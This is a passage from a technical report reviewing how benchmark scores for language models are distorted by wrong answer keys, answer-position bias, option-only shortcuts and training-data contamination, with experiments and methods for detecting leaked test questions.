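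### Saturation and wrong answer keys

A benchmark is saturated when the best models are so close to the highest attainable score that the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. That score is often below 100% because some answer keys are wrong. If a fraction e of the keys are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer scores 1 − e.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimated how common such errors are in MMLU. Fourteen experts checked 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects, producing a corrected sample called MMLU-Redux. They checked first whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and finally whether that option matched the answer key. They looked up the original source where they could. Some errors came from copying, for example when one option was split in two and pushed the last one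 off the list.

Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. Machine learning has one of the higher error rates among the computing subjects, with errors in more than 10% of the sampled questions. Most of its questions came from exam papers, assignments and online quizzes. The usual fault is unclear wording, and some questions rely on outdated knowledge.

A good model may still choose the answer key's option on an unclear question. If 10 out of 100 questions are faulty and a model with perfect knowledge agrees with the key on a quarter of those, it would score about 92.5%. A second model that scored 95% would look better, but it might only have been luckier on the faulty questions or have learned the key.

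Gema and colleagues looked for signs of such learning. Models usually did worse on the faulty questions, but in professional law and formal logic they did about as well or better. The researchers suggest that the models may have memorised the answer keys. A simpler explanation for the law results is that many of the questions are based on US law without stating it. This counts as a fault, but a model that assumes US law will still choose the answer in the key.

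Removing the faulty questions also changed the models' ranking. In virology, where 57% of the questions had errors, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to joint first, but its original score was only 3 points below the leader's. Only 43 sound questions remained, and the ten models' scores on them correspond to between 37 and 40 correct answers. The errors in the key hid the models' true accuracy in virology, but the corrected sample is too small to rank them.

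The computing subjects in MMLU also have too few questions. At 90% accuracy, the standard error on 100 questions is 3 points, so the gap between a strong 2024 model's score and the highest attainable score is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in one score. These subjects cannot separate the strongest models of 2026. They are still useful for testing small models, which can score anywhere between chance and the attainable maximum.

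CSEPrompts and the Romanian set are also best suited to smaller models. Each has only 100 questions, and only 20 of the Romanian ones are hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each of those 20 three times and was right in 46 of the 60 attempts, which left little room for the much stronger models that followed to score higher. CS-Bench left more room in 2024, when GPT-4o scored 64.2% on its reasoning questions and 77.0% on its knowledge questions. However, those scores are more than two years old, so CS-Bench may no longer distinguish between the best models.

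CodeMMLU appears to leave the most room for improvement, but some of that room may come from faults in the test. On the questions about programming syntax, GPT-3.5 scored 61.7%, the small Mistral 7B scored 54.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8%. The two older models are unlikely to handle programming languages better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Manh and colleagues describe checking the quiz questions for clarity and relevance, but not checking whether the answer key is right. Their marking script also accepts only a few forms of reply and counts anything else as unanswered, which could penalise models that write long explanations.

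The published CodeMMLU figures are also inconsistent, with GPT-4o scoring 56.4% in one table and 65.0% in another. Its row in the first table is identical to a Qwen model's, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. A low best score on CodeMMLU is therefore not good evidence that the strongest models of 2026 still do badly on its questions.

### Choosing a program and writing one

Even with a sound answer key, a multiple-choice test may not measure much of a model's ability to write code. Part of CodeMMLU tests this directly, using problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. In HumanEval, the model writes a function and the researcher runs it against tests, whereas in CodeMMLU the model picks the correct function from four options.

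Manh and colleagues also moved the correct function between positions A, B, C and D. A model that can identify the correct function should do equally well wherever it appears. The last column is the average over the four positions.

| Model | Writes the program (%) | Correct at A | Correct at B | Correct at C | Correct at D | Average choosing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B Python | 40.5 | 0.0 | 90.2 | 14.0 | 0.6 | 26.2 |
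| CodeLlama 34B Instruct | 50.8 | 9.2 | 84.8 | 65.2 | 46.3 | 51.4 |
| Phind CodeLlama 34B | 72.0 | 6.1 | 90.9 | 75.0 | 46.3 | 54.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 40.2 | 22.6 | 74.4 | 72.0 | 63.4 | 58.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.4 | 51.2 | 43.3 | 47.6 | 54.9 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | 90.2 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 71.3 | 70.1 | 75.0 |

CodeLlama 7B Python chose B almost regardless of the question, so it scored very high on this test when the correct answer was always B and very low when it was always A. Its average over the four positions was 26.2%, close to the 25% that a model would get by always choosing B. Yet it could write a correct program for two problems in five. Its multiple-choice score therefore shows that it could not handle the format, and is no guide to its coding ability.

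The scores of stronger models depended less on the position of the correct answer. GPT-4o's scores varied by about 10 points at most, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ranged from 79.3% to 90.2%. A 10-point range is still larger than many reported differences between models. Researchers can cancel out a model's preference for a letter by testing each question with the correct answer in every position and averaging the scores, although this takes four times as many runs.

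After averaging, choosing an answer is not consistently easier or harder than writing code. Mixtral scored 18 points higher when choosing than when writing, while GPT-4o scored 15 points lower and Phind CodeLlama 17 points lower. Small differences in this comparison are unreliable because the paper's HumanEval scores are inconsistent. The paper lists CodeLlama 34B Instruct at 50.8% in one table and 41.5% in another.

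Manh and colleagues found that models often solved a problem in one format, multiple choice or code writing, and failed it in the other. They suggest that code-writing tests may overestimate a model's understanding because solutions to those tests leak into training data. Leaked solutions may explain part of the difference, but the correct options in the multiple-choice version are HumanEval's own published solutions, so a model that had memorised them should have recognised them too. Another possible reason is that some of the wrong options are nearly right, so the model has to find a subtle bug in someone else's program, which is a different task from writing its own.

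CSEPrompts shows an even larger difference for some models. Magicoder, a code model, wrote correct programs for an average of 75% of the tasks across four sets, while Llama 3 8B averaged 45%. But on the multiple-choice questions, Magicoder scored 17% and Llama 3 scored 52%. Three other code models scored 10% or less on these questions.

Those scores are below what guessing would usually achieve on questions with four options. Some questions have several correct answers, which lowers the chance level, but a model that understands Python well enough to write it should not do worse than guessing. The most likely explanation is that these models did not answer in the form the researchers asked for. Raihan and colleagues similarly suggest that the models' specialisation in generating code did not suit multiple-choice prompts.

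By contrast, Song and colleagues found that models with higher CS-Bench scores also tended to write better code. They compared general-purpose models on CS-Bench, HumanEval and MBPP, another set of Python tasks, and found correlations above 0.9, where 1 means that the scores rise together in a straight line.

But this correlation can arise even if the two skills aren't closely linked. Larger models with better training tend to do better at almost everything, and Song and colleagues found similar correlations between CS-Bench and mathematics. Contamination could add to the correlation if developers who collect the most web text also pick up the most questions of both kinds.

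Models with extra training on code provide a better test, because that training is meant to improve programming in particular. CodeLlama 7B scored 43.3% on CS-Bench, compared with 41.1% for the chat version of Llama 2 at the same size. At 13 billion parameters, Llama 2 scored higher, with 45.5% to CodeLlama's 44.5%. WizardCoder, another code model of that size, scored 39.4%.

CodeLlama improved by about 8 points at both sizes on knowledge of data structures and algorithms, the topic closest to programming, but its score fell on knowledge of computer organisation. A multiple-choice score for computer science can therefore help rank general-purpose models, but it can fail to reflect a large improvement in coding.

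### Answering without the question

A model can also get a multiple-choice question right without reading the stem. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes training a small model, Qwen3 4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. The model was trained on some of a benchmark's questions and tested on others, so it could not memorise the test answers.

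On MMLU, the model got 39% right, where guessing would get 25%. On *MMLU-Pro* (2024), a harder benchmark of 12,032 questions that combines revised MMLU questions with science problems from other sources, it got 41%. Most of those questions have ten options, so guessing would get about 10%. After the correction for guessing, these scores correspond to identifying the correct answer to about 19% of the MMLU questions and 34% of the MMLU-Pro ones.

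The extra options in MMLU-Pro were supposed to make guessing harder. GPT-4 Turbo generated many of them, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that wrong options (distractors) from a language model differ from correct answers in ways that another model can learn to detect. CodeMMLU and other sets with machine-generated distractors could have the same weakness.

Special training makes this shortcut easier to find. Without that training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when the researchers asked it to choose from the options alone. They also note that a model may not use such shortcuts when it can see the question. Their experiment measures how much the options reveal about the answer, not how much this contributes to an ordinary score.

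*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* tested 12 models on three benchmarks, both with the full question and with only the answer options. With only the options, every model beat guessing, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on a set of school science questions. Letting the models reason first improved their accuracy significantly in 25 of 36 comparisons with the full question, but in only 15 of 36 with the options alone.

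The researchers then read 180 of the models' written explanations for the science questions. Some relied on superficial clues. In one case, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and the model chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which was also a correct answer to the hidden question, the model answered incorrectly.

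In other cases, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or worked out what the question must have been. When a model guessed the question and then chose the right answer, its guess matched the meaning of the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong answer. Relying on superficial clues was associated with failure. The researchers conclude that success without the stem does not always mean that a question is bad or that a model is cheating. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for auditing benchmarks, likewise asks the model to guess the missing question.

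The list question from the start shows how this could work for programming. Its four options are "a b c", "a a a", "c c c" and "c b a", where the first is the original order. A programmer who saw only the options would suspect that the hidden program loops over a list, and might guess that it reverses the list, because the original order would be a dull answer. That takes some knowledge of programming and of how teachers write questions, but not tracing the program.

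A model could also succeed without the stem because it memorized the question during training. None of the guessed questions matched an original word for word, but the researchers say they cannot rule out leakage, since a model can memorize a question's content without its wording. The written explanations may also leave out what actually led to an answer, although they passed several checks. In one check, another model could usually identify from the explanation which option the first had chosen.

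### Taking the options away

If the options give too much help, a researcher can leave them out. In answer matching, as Chandak and colleagues call it, a model is given only the stem and answers in its own words. A second model then checks whether this answer means the same thing as the one in the key, which it can do without solving the problem itself.

The researchers first tried this on difficult mathematics problems, because a program can check the answers reliably. They measured how well each marking method agreed with the program, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Answer matching reached 0.97, even with a very small model as the marker. Ordinary multiple-choice marking reached only 0.26, mostly because the model being tested could choose the right option for problems it could not solve without seeing the options.

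As a marker, DeepSeek V3 reached 0.98 when it could compare an answer with the key, but 0.72 when it had to judge correctness by itself. This helps explain why GPT-4 was an unreliable marker in the EPFL study, although many of the answers there were longer and harder to mark.

For questions with answers in ordinary language, Chandak and colleagues compared automatic marks with human marks on 800 answers from four models. The questions came from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. When recent models did the marking, they agreed with a human marker about as well as another human did. Without answer options, scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points and the models' ranking changed. Some open-weight models dropped several places, while several of OpenAI's rose.

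Some questions don't work without their options. More than half of those the researchers examined were too vague or had several possible answers, so they kept 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. Among questions about code, "What does this program print?" has one answer, which a researcher can often mark by comparing text, without a second model, but "Which of these statements is true?" makes no sense without the statements. The 110 output questions in the Carnegie Mellon set would therefore be easy to convert to open-ended form, but the 70 that ask for a true or false statement would not.

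Scores fell only slightly when Dumitran and colleagues removed the options from the Romanian contest's computing questions. The contest's question writers had tried to write options that would not help anyone solve the problem, and the result suggests that they largely succeeded. How much the options help a model therefore depends on the questions, so not every exam will show the large drop seen on GPQA-Diamond.

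Access to Python made a bigger difference. More than half of the models' answers relied on a script. Without scripts, DeepSeek V3's score on hard questions fell from 41% to 28%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 35% to 20%. The contest score therefore partly measures the ability to write code, even though the final answer is a letter.

Neither answer matching nor a script removes contamination, because a model that has memorised the answer key can write out an answer as easily as choose it. Dumitran and colleagues argue that models are unlikely to have memorised the answers to their questions, because the problems were online but nobody had published them with the correct answers as a data set. They acknowledge that models may have seen the problems, and suggest this as one reason why four of the six models did better in Romanian than in English. Those four differences were between 1 and 5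 points, small enough to be due to chance on 100 questions, and the translation may also have made some problems less clear.

### Writing tests leak too

Replacing multiple-choice questions with programming tasks does not solve the problem of exposure either. In SWE-bench, a widely used test, a model has to fix real bugs in public software projects. The tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the original discussions and fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training. A checked subset, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks.

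Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested whether models had memorized these tasks. They gave each model the task's identifier and a small part of the bug report, but no access to the project's files or the fix. They then revealed more of the report step by step, while human experts checked whether the model produced details it had not been given. For each model, more than 65% of the tasks showed evidence of leakage, and for more than 18%, the model produced parts of the actual fix or of the tests that check it.

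The lower figure is stronger evidence because the 65% includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which it might work out from the bug report and general knowledge of a famous project. The exact lines of a fix would be much harder to guess, though a model might still guess them if the fix is short and obvious.

Chen and colleagues also reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, rearranged the code and rewrote parts of it, without changing what the programs did. The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that the models solved then fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same changes did not reduce their success on tasks from after the models' release, although they needed more steps. This makes it less likely that the changes simply made the tasks harder, and suggests that part of the original score came from familiarity with the projects.

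## Experiments that put test questions into training

The inflation formula uses a model's accuracy on questions it has seen and its accuracy on questions it has not. Outsiders rarely have these numbers, but researchers who control the training can measure both. They add some test questions to the training data, hold back comparable ones, and compare the model's scores on the two groups. If they choose the added questions at random, those questions are no easier on average than the rest, so the gap between the scores is due to exposure.

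### Why a planted question raises the score

Suppose a page in the training data contains the list question from the start of this report, followed by the correct answer, D. Training adjusts the model's weights so that each token on the page, including that D, becomes slightly more probable after the tokens before it. When a researcher later tests the model with the same question, the model is more likely to choose D than it would have been without that page.

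Training on a test question can change a model's answer even if it makes the correct option only slightly more likely. If the model would otherwise have given the wrong option A a probability of 35% and the correct option D 30%, a shift of a few points from A to D is enough to make it answer correctly. A model can therefore gain marks on a question that it could not recite.

If a page gives a question without its answer, training on it makes the model more familiar with the question and all four options but doesn't teach it which option is correct. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) shows one such page from a public collection of web text. It reproduces a school science question about the best material for insulating an icehouse and lists four options, but doesn't give the answer. Such pages probably inflate scores less than pages with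 answers, but this is inferred from how training works, because most experiments have planted questions together with their answers.

What a model memorises can depend closely on the format of the question. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on web text containing planted test questions. Some of these came from WinoGrande, a set of sentences that each have a gap and two candidate words to fill it. When the researchers planted the sentences as multiple-choice questions but tested the models with gap-filling exercises, the models did worse on the planted sentences than on sentences they had never seen.

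WinoGrande sentences also come in pairs, in which a small change of wording reverses the answer. After training on one sentence of a pair, the models did worse on the other sentence than on unseen sentences, as if they were repeating the answer they had memorised for the first.

### Copies, model size and the amount of other text

Bordt and von Luxburg, who had given ChatGPT the Tübingen exam, also worked on *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* with other researchers. The team pooled questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU, and removed near-duplicates. They kept 10,000 questions out of the training text and inserted others at random points in it, repeating each of these between 4 and 144 times. Each copy contained the question and the text of the correct answer. The researchers scored each model by comparing the probabilities it gave to the answer texts.

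The table shows accuracy in percent for models trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. That ratio comes from the Chinchilla scaling law, an estimate of how best to divide computing power between a larger model and more text.

| Parameters | Held back | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
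| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Putting four copies of each test question into the training data raised scores by about 6 points for the smallest model and 15 or 16 for the two largest. Bordt and colleagues estimate from the 774-million-parameter model's gain that a single copy could add as much as 3 points. In early trials, a single copy often added one or two points, which was about the size of the measurement error. One copy of 10,000 questions takes up about half a million tokens, or 0.003% of the 774-million-parameter model's training data.

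These gains come almost entirely from memorization. A heavily contaminated model scored 42.2% on the held-back questions, compared with 41.9% for a model trained without any planted questions. Training on thousands of test questions had not made the contaminated model noticeably better at others of the same kind. Wei and colleagues likewise found little or no improvement on unseen questions. In their models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single planted copy was enough to raise accuracy on several of the planted tests.

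The amount of other text matters as much as the number of copies. Twelve copies added 18 points when the 124-million-parameter model read about 40 tokens per parameter, but had no measurable effect when it read about 300. Modern models are closer to the second case. Meta reportedly trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200 per parameter.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with much more text. Their model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 210 billion tokens, about 140 per parameter. Four copies of the test questions added about 1 point to its score, and 144 copies added 19. The same numbers of copies had added 16 and 43 points for the 1.6-billion-parameter model in the table, which was trained on far less text.

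A separate experiment added the questions and answers of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, to the training text of a partly trained model. The model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a harder set from the same family, rose by 6.2 points. The planted questions made up roughly 1% of the text, a far higher concentration than in the other experiments. Training on one test can therefore raise the score on a related one, at least when the concentration is high. Programming quizzes may be prone to this because so many of them reuse the same few exercises.

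### How a model forgets a question

Each batch of training text changes a model's weights a little, and later batches change them again, so the effect of a page fades unless later text reinforces it. To measure how long this takes, Bordt and colleagues inserted questions during an early stretch of the 124-million-parameter model's training and then continued with clean text. After another 2.5 billion tokens, even the questions with four copies still had an advantage. After roughly 12 billion, the advantage was gone, even for questions with 144 copies.

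The model needed fresh text to keep forgetting the test questions. When the researchers instead trained it repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its memory of them faded only partway before leveling off.

Part of the fading has a simple mathematical form. The usual training algorithm shrinks every weight slightly at each step, a practice called weight decay. If γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and λ is the strength of the decay, then after T further steps the share of an earlier change that remains is

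(1 − γλ)^T ≈ e^(−γλT).

With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, for example, about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. In practice the learning rate varies, so the exact expression is a product with one factor for each step.

In the experiments, models forgot questions faster than this formula predicts, because new text also overwrites what the model learned from old text. The researchers therefore use the formula to estimate forgetting conservatively in training runs that they could not afford to repeat. They estimate that by the end of training, OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 the first 10%. The Llama 3 estimate assumes a value for the weight decay. Both estimates are extrapolations, since early text also influences how later training proceeds.

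Researchers took a partly trained version of OLMo-7B and added four copies of every question from four benchmarks to its training data, which raised accuracy by an average of 17 points. They then resumed ordinary training, and after 13% of the remaining schedule, 87% of the gain had disappeared. On two of the benchmarks, the score no longer differed significantly from that of a model trained without the added questions, and on the other two it was about 2 points higher.

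Late exposure should therefore matter most, and Wei and colleagues tested this by planting the same material in different quarters of a 1-billion-parameter model's training. The finished model had not memorised material that appeared only in the first quarter. Material that appeared only in the last quarter left a stronger memory than material spread over the whole run. Bordt and colleagues had found the strongest effect for questions spread evenly through training, but they compared questions whose random positions happened to fall early or late, which is a weaker test than placing every copy in one quarter.

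### Training on test questions at the end

The training stages after pretraining use far less text, so a test question that enters there makes up a larger share of the data, and the model has less time to forget it. Researchers can imitate this with little compute by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small data set.

Training on test questions raises scores by widely varying amounts. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) reports gains of 1.9 to 78.7 percentage points after intensive fine-tuning, depending on the model and the test. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes lighter contamination, using two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. One was trained on 15,000 clean examples, and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six benchmarks, mostly in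 mathematics. The contaminated copy scored 53.3% on average and the clean one 42.5%. The contaminated copy's score on one competition paper from 2025 rose from 21.7% to 40.0%, but its score on another paper did not change. Training on 1.2 million clean examples gave a higher average than either, at 61.2%.

Fine-tuning can change a score for reasons unrelated to memory. It may teach the model to reply in the required form, or it may damage skills the model already had. *CleanScore* (2026) reports an experiment in which 100 questions were leaked into training and 100 others were not. Accuracy rose by 15 points on the leaked questions and fell by 9 on the others, so the estimated effect of the leak was 24 points, with a confidence interval from 8 to 40. Comparing only the leaked questions before and after training would have given an estimate of 15. In an earlier attempt to plant questions,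 accuracy on the planted ones fell by 22 points relative to untouched ones, even when the test used the exact wording from training.

In *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*, Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026) randomly split the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro into two halves and fine-tuned models with 3 billion parameters. They trained the contaminated model on the first half and the comparison model on the second, and added the same 110,000 unrelated examples to both training sets. Because both models trained on MMLU-Pro questions, any difference between them on the first half comes from having seen those particular questions.

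The team also trained several contaminated models on the same data in different orders. The models disagreed more on the questions where exposure had helped them most. Which questions a model memorises therefore depends partly on the order of its training data, and training again in a different order could inflate scores on different questions.

### Reworded and translated questions

Test questions can also enter training data in reworded form, because web pages often reword them and developers increasingly train on text that other models have rewritten. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed how much training on reworded questions can raise a model's score. They had a strong language model rephrase the MMLU test questions or translate them into Chinese, fine-tuned Llama 2 on the results in 16 passes,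 and tested it on the original English questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training material | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.3 | 54.8 |
| English, only the stem reworded | 88.5 | 89.9 |
| English, stem and options reworded | 82.0 | 85.9 |
| Chinese, only the stem translated | 91.1 | 93.7 |
| Chinese, stem and options translated | 74.3 | 80.9 |

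With these scores, a 13-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4, then the strongest model available. Models did better when the options kept their original wording, presumably because they could match an answer to text from their training data. Yang and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on other questions in the same format, so some of the gain may come from practice with multiple-choice questions, though practice alone is unlikely to add 30 or 40 points.

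They ran a similar experiment with HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. After training on rewritten Python solutions, the 13-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama solved 81.1% of the tasks, up from 36.0% and above GPT-4's 67.0%. Training on the same solutions translated into C raised the score only to 48.2%. Leaking a programming quiz in one language may therefore raise scores in another by much less, although 12 points is still a large gain.

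Wei and colleagues seem to contradict these results. They planted paraphrases of MMLU questions in pretraining, and the models could not answer the originals. But they scattered the paraphrases through 100 billion tokens instead of concentrating them at the end. The models were also weak. Without any planted questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 28.0% on MMLU after that much training, barely better than guessing. A model that cannot yet handle multiple-choice questions has little chance of connecting a paraphrase with the original.

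The same team got the opposite result with invented biographies. Models trained on several paraphrases of a biography could supply the person's details in response to new wordings. At high numbers of copies, when the prompt gave only the person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model did this better after training on paraphrases than after training on exact repetitions. Exam questions that ask for a fact, such as what `**` does in Python, resemble these biographies more than questions that require tracing a program do.

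In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (January 2026) fine-tuned four small models on English MMLU material plus none, a tenth, half or all of the test questions translated into Arabic. The table shows the models' accuracy on the English test, in percent.

| Model | None | A tenth | Half | All | Gain from all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 | 11.3 |
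| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 58.1 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2 | 38.1 | 38.9 | 43.1 | 9.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0 | 24.4 | 26.1 | 28.4 | 6.4 |

Every model improved with each increase in exposure, but memory of particular answers may explain only part of this. The Llama model gained 4.9 points after training on a tenth of the questions. If all of that gain came from remembering them, its accuracy on those questions must have risen by 49 points, and training on the whole test should have added about 49 points overall, but it added only 9.9. Adding Arabic questions also increased the amount of training, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge, and the model may have become better at answering questions of this type. Gemma began below the 25% expected from guessing, so it too may mainly have learned the format. Mistral's results fit memory better, since it gained almost nothing until at least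 half of the test was in its training data.

### The Soofi S accident

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes an accidental leak, unlike the deliberate ones in the experiments above. Its model, Soofi S, has about 32 billion parameters, uses about 3 billion of them for each token, and was trained on roughly 27 trillion tokens. In July 2026, shortly after publishing their first report, the developers disclosed that paraphrased questions from GPQA, the set of very difficult science questions, had entered its training data.

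The questions entered the training data through QA-base, a collection the team had assembled for annealing, the later stage of pretraining when the learning rate falls and the data is of higher quality. QA-base was supposed to contain paraphrases, in English and German, of the training portions of 25 benchmarks. Many benchmarks have a training portion that developers may use and a test portion that they should not. GPQA has only test questions, but the site that hosts them labels the single file "train" by default. The team's software selected files by label, so it took the whole test, including the GPQA-Diamond subset that the team used to evaluate Soofi S.

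The team did not notice the contamination. During annealing, the score on GPQA-Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when the paraphrased questions were added. Scores on other tests also rose, by 9.0 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU and 18.3 points on HumanEval. QA-base made up about 0.05% of the data in this stage, and GPQA was a fraction of that. Members of the public found the questions by reading the team's published data set, and the team then confirmed the mistake.

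The 11-point rise probably includes some improvement that a model trained without the test questions would also have shown during annealing. Droste and colleagues call the curve "slow inflation", but they did not train such a model for comparison, so the effect of the questions could be anywhere from nothing to most of the rise. The case does show that a steady learning curve is not evidence of clean data.

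A wider check found that the same labelling problem had let in three other tests, none of which the team had used in its report. The developers withdrew their GPQA scores, recalculated their averages for every model in the comparison and released a corrected version of QA-base. They now check each source against a list of approved training portions, a step that would have prevented the accident. They also search the final data for runs of words that match their tests, but this can easily miss paraphrases like the ones in QA-base.

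### From these models to a commercial one

In the worked examples, a model correctly answered 95% of the questions it had seen. The experiments suggest that figure is realistic for heavy exposure but far too high for a handful of copies in pretraining. The table shows how much four of the measured gains would add to a quiz score if a fifth of the questions had been in the training data.

| Type of exposure | Gain on seen questions | Added to the whole score |
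|---|---|---|
| 4 copies, about 140 tokens per parameter (Bordt and Pawelczyk) | 1 point | 0.2 points |
| 4 copies, about 20 tokens per parameter (Bordt and colleagues) | 16 points | 3 points |
| 144 copies, about 140 tokens per parameter (Bordt and Pawelczyk) | 19 points | 4 points |
| 16 passes over reworded questions at the end (Yang and colleagues, 13B model) | 31 points | 6 points |

Nobody knows which row is closest for a commercial model. Larger models memorise from fewer copies, which suggests bigger gains than in the small models that researchers can afford to train from scratch. But commercial models are also trained on far more text, which suggests smaller gains, and a strong model has less to gain because it already answers most beginners' questions correctly. Bordt and colleagues caution that their results need further testing above 7 billion parameters.

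The number of copies is just as uncertain. Developers usually remove exact duplicates from their data, but a popular quiz may survive in many slightly different versions. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren et al., 2026) describes research in which models pieced memories together from such near-copies, so removing exact duplicates would not always leave the equivalent of a single copy.

The amount of inflation also depends on the kind of question. MMLU includes some computing questions, but these studies do not report separate gains for them, and HumanEval tests program writing, not multiple choice. Scores on questions about what a program prints may be unusually easy to inflate, because a model that recalls the output does not need to trace the code. Scores on questions about basic Python rules probably have less room for inflation, because the training data will already include many tutorials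 that state those rules.

A few stray copies of an online quiz early in pretraining are therefore less of a concern than question-and-answer material added near the end. Several developers use such material. Droste and colleagues describe QA-base as analogous to data in the training mixes of Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, which is also derived from benchmarks. A programming course's quiz could enter such a collection under a misleading label, as GPQA did. If the developer did not publish the data, no outsider could find the quiz by reading the files.

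## Searching for the questions in training data and on the web

The most direct way to find out whether a model saw a question during training is to search the training data for it. Anyone with enough computing power can do this if the developer has published the data. Otherwise, an outsider can only search the web for the question and guess whether the developer collected the pages that contain it.

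### Matching runs of words

Most searches look for n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens, that a question shares with the training text. For the question about reversing a list, without its options, a search with n set to 8 would check whether any eight consecutive words or tokens also appear in the training text.

1. Put the question in lower case and replace punctuation and symbols with spaces. This leaves 20 words: "what does this program print letters a b c result for x in letters result insert 0 x print result".
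2. List every run of eight consecutive words. There are 13, from "what does this program print letters a b" to "in letters result insert 0 x print result".
3. Look for each run in the training text, prepared in the same way.
4. Divide the number of runs found by 13, and flag the question if the share is above a threshold, say 30%.

A page with an exact copy of the question matches all 13 runs of eight words. A page with the same question, but with the list named `items` instead of `letters`, matches none, because the name is the sixth and fourteenth word and so appears in every run. The search misses this page, although the program does the same thing and has the same answer.

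The opposite mistake happens with code that many programs share:

```
What does this program print?

import numpy as np
import pandas as pd
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt
print(np.arange(3))
```

This question has 22 words, so it contains 15 runs of eight consecutive words. Six of those runs lie entirely within the three import lines, which many data analysis programs begin with. These six make the overlap at least 40%, so the search flags the question even if nobody has published it.

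Changing n reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With runs of three words, the copy with the renamed list would share 12 of 18 runs with the original, or 67%. But a run that short can be as common as "for x in", so the search would also flag many unrelated programs.

### Searches of published training data

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, made exact search practical for very large collections by building a compressed index of 46 terabytes of text. The index covers the Pile (a public training set from 2020), DCLM-baseline (a selection from about ten years of web crawls), and three crawls from early 2025. They searched for runs of characters instead of words, taking a 50-character run starting at every word of a question, and called the question dirty if at least 80% of the runs appeared in the collection.

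By this standard, 27.7% of a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions were dirty in DCLM-baseline, and 13.2% were dirty in the Pile. Xu and colleagues then had a language model sort the matches for all 24 benchmarks they had searched for. In DCLM-baseline, 83% of the dirty questions appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and 11% appeared without the answer. In a January 2025 crawl, 30% appeared without the answer.

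False alarms made up 1% to 3% of the matches, and they came from very short questions. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?" matched a line in unrelated dialogue. A one-line true/false statement about Python could also match unrelated text.

The search found almost no contamination in the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, both sets of short Python tasks. None of the HumanEval tasks was dirty in the Pile or DCLM-baseline, and only 0.4% of the MBPP tasks were dirty in DCLM-baseline. But the search was for the wording of the tasks, and a model can also learn from a page that contains only the solution.

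Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched for benchmark solutions in the Pile's code and the Python files of the Stack, a large public collection of code from GitHub. They compared each solution with every stretch of code of the same length, counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. They then ran the 500 closest matches through Dolos, a plagiarism detector for student programs that compares structure and ignores names and layout. They gave each match the higher of its two scores and counted a task as seen if any match scored 100, the maximum.

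Comparing the structure of code helps find matches when variables have been renamed. One MBPP solution checks whether all the numbers in a list are different, and the Stack contains a function that applies the same test to a graph. The pair scored 79 for character similarity and 93 for structural similarity. However, Dolos also gave a perfect score of 100 to a pair in which one function counts the numbers that are at least zero and the other counts those that are at most zero.

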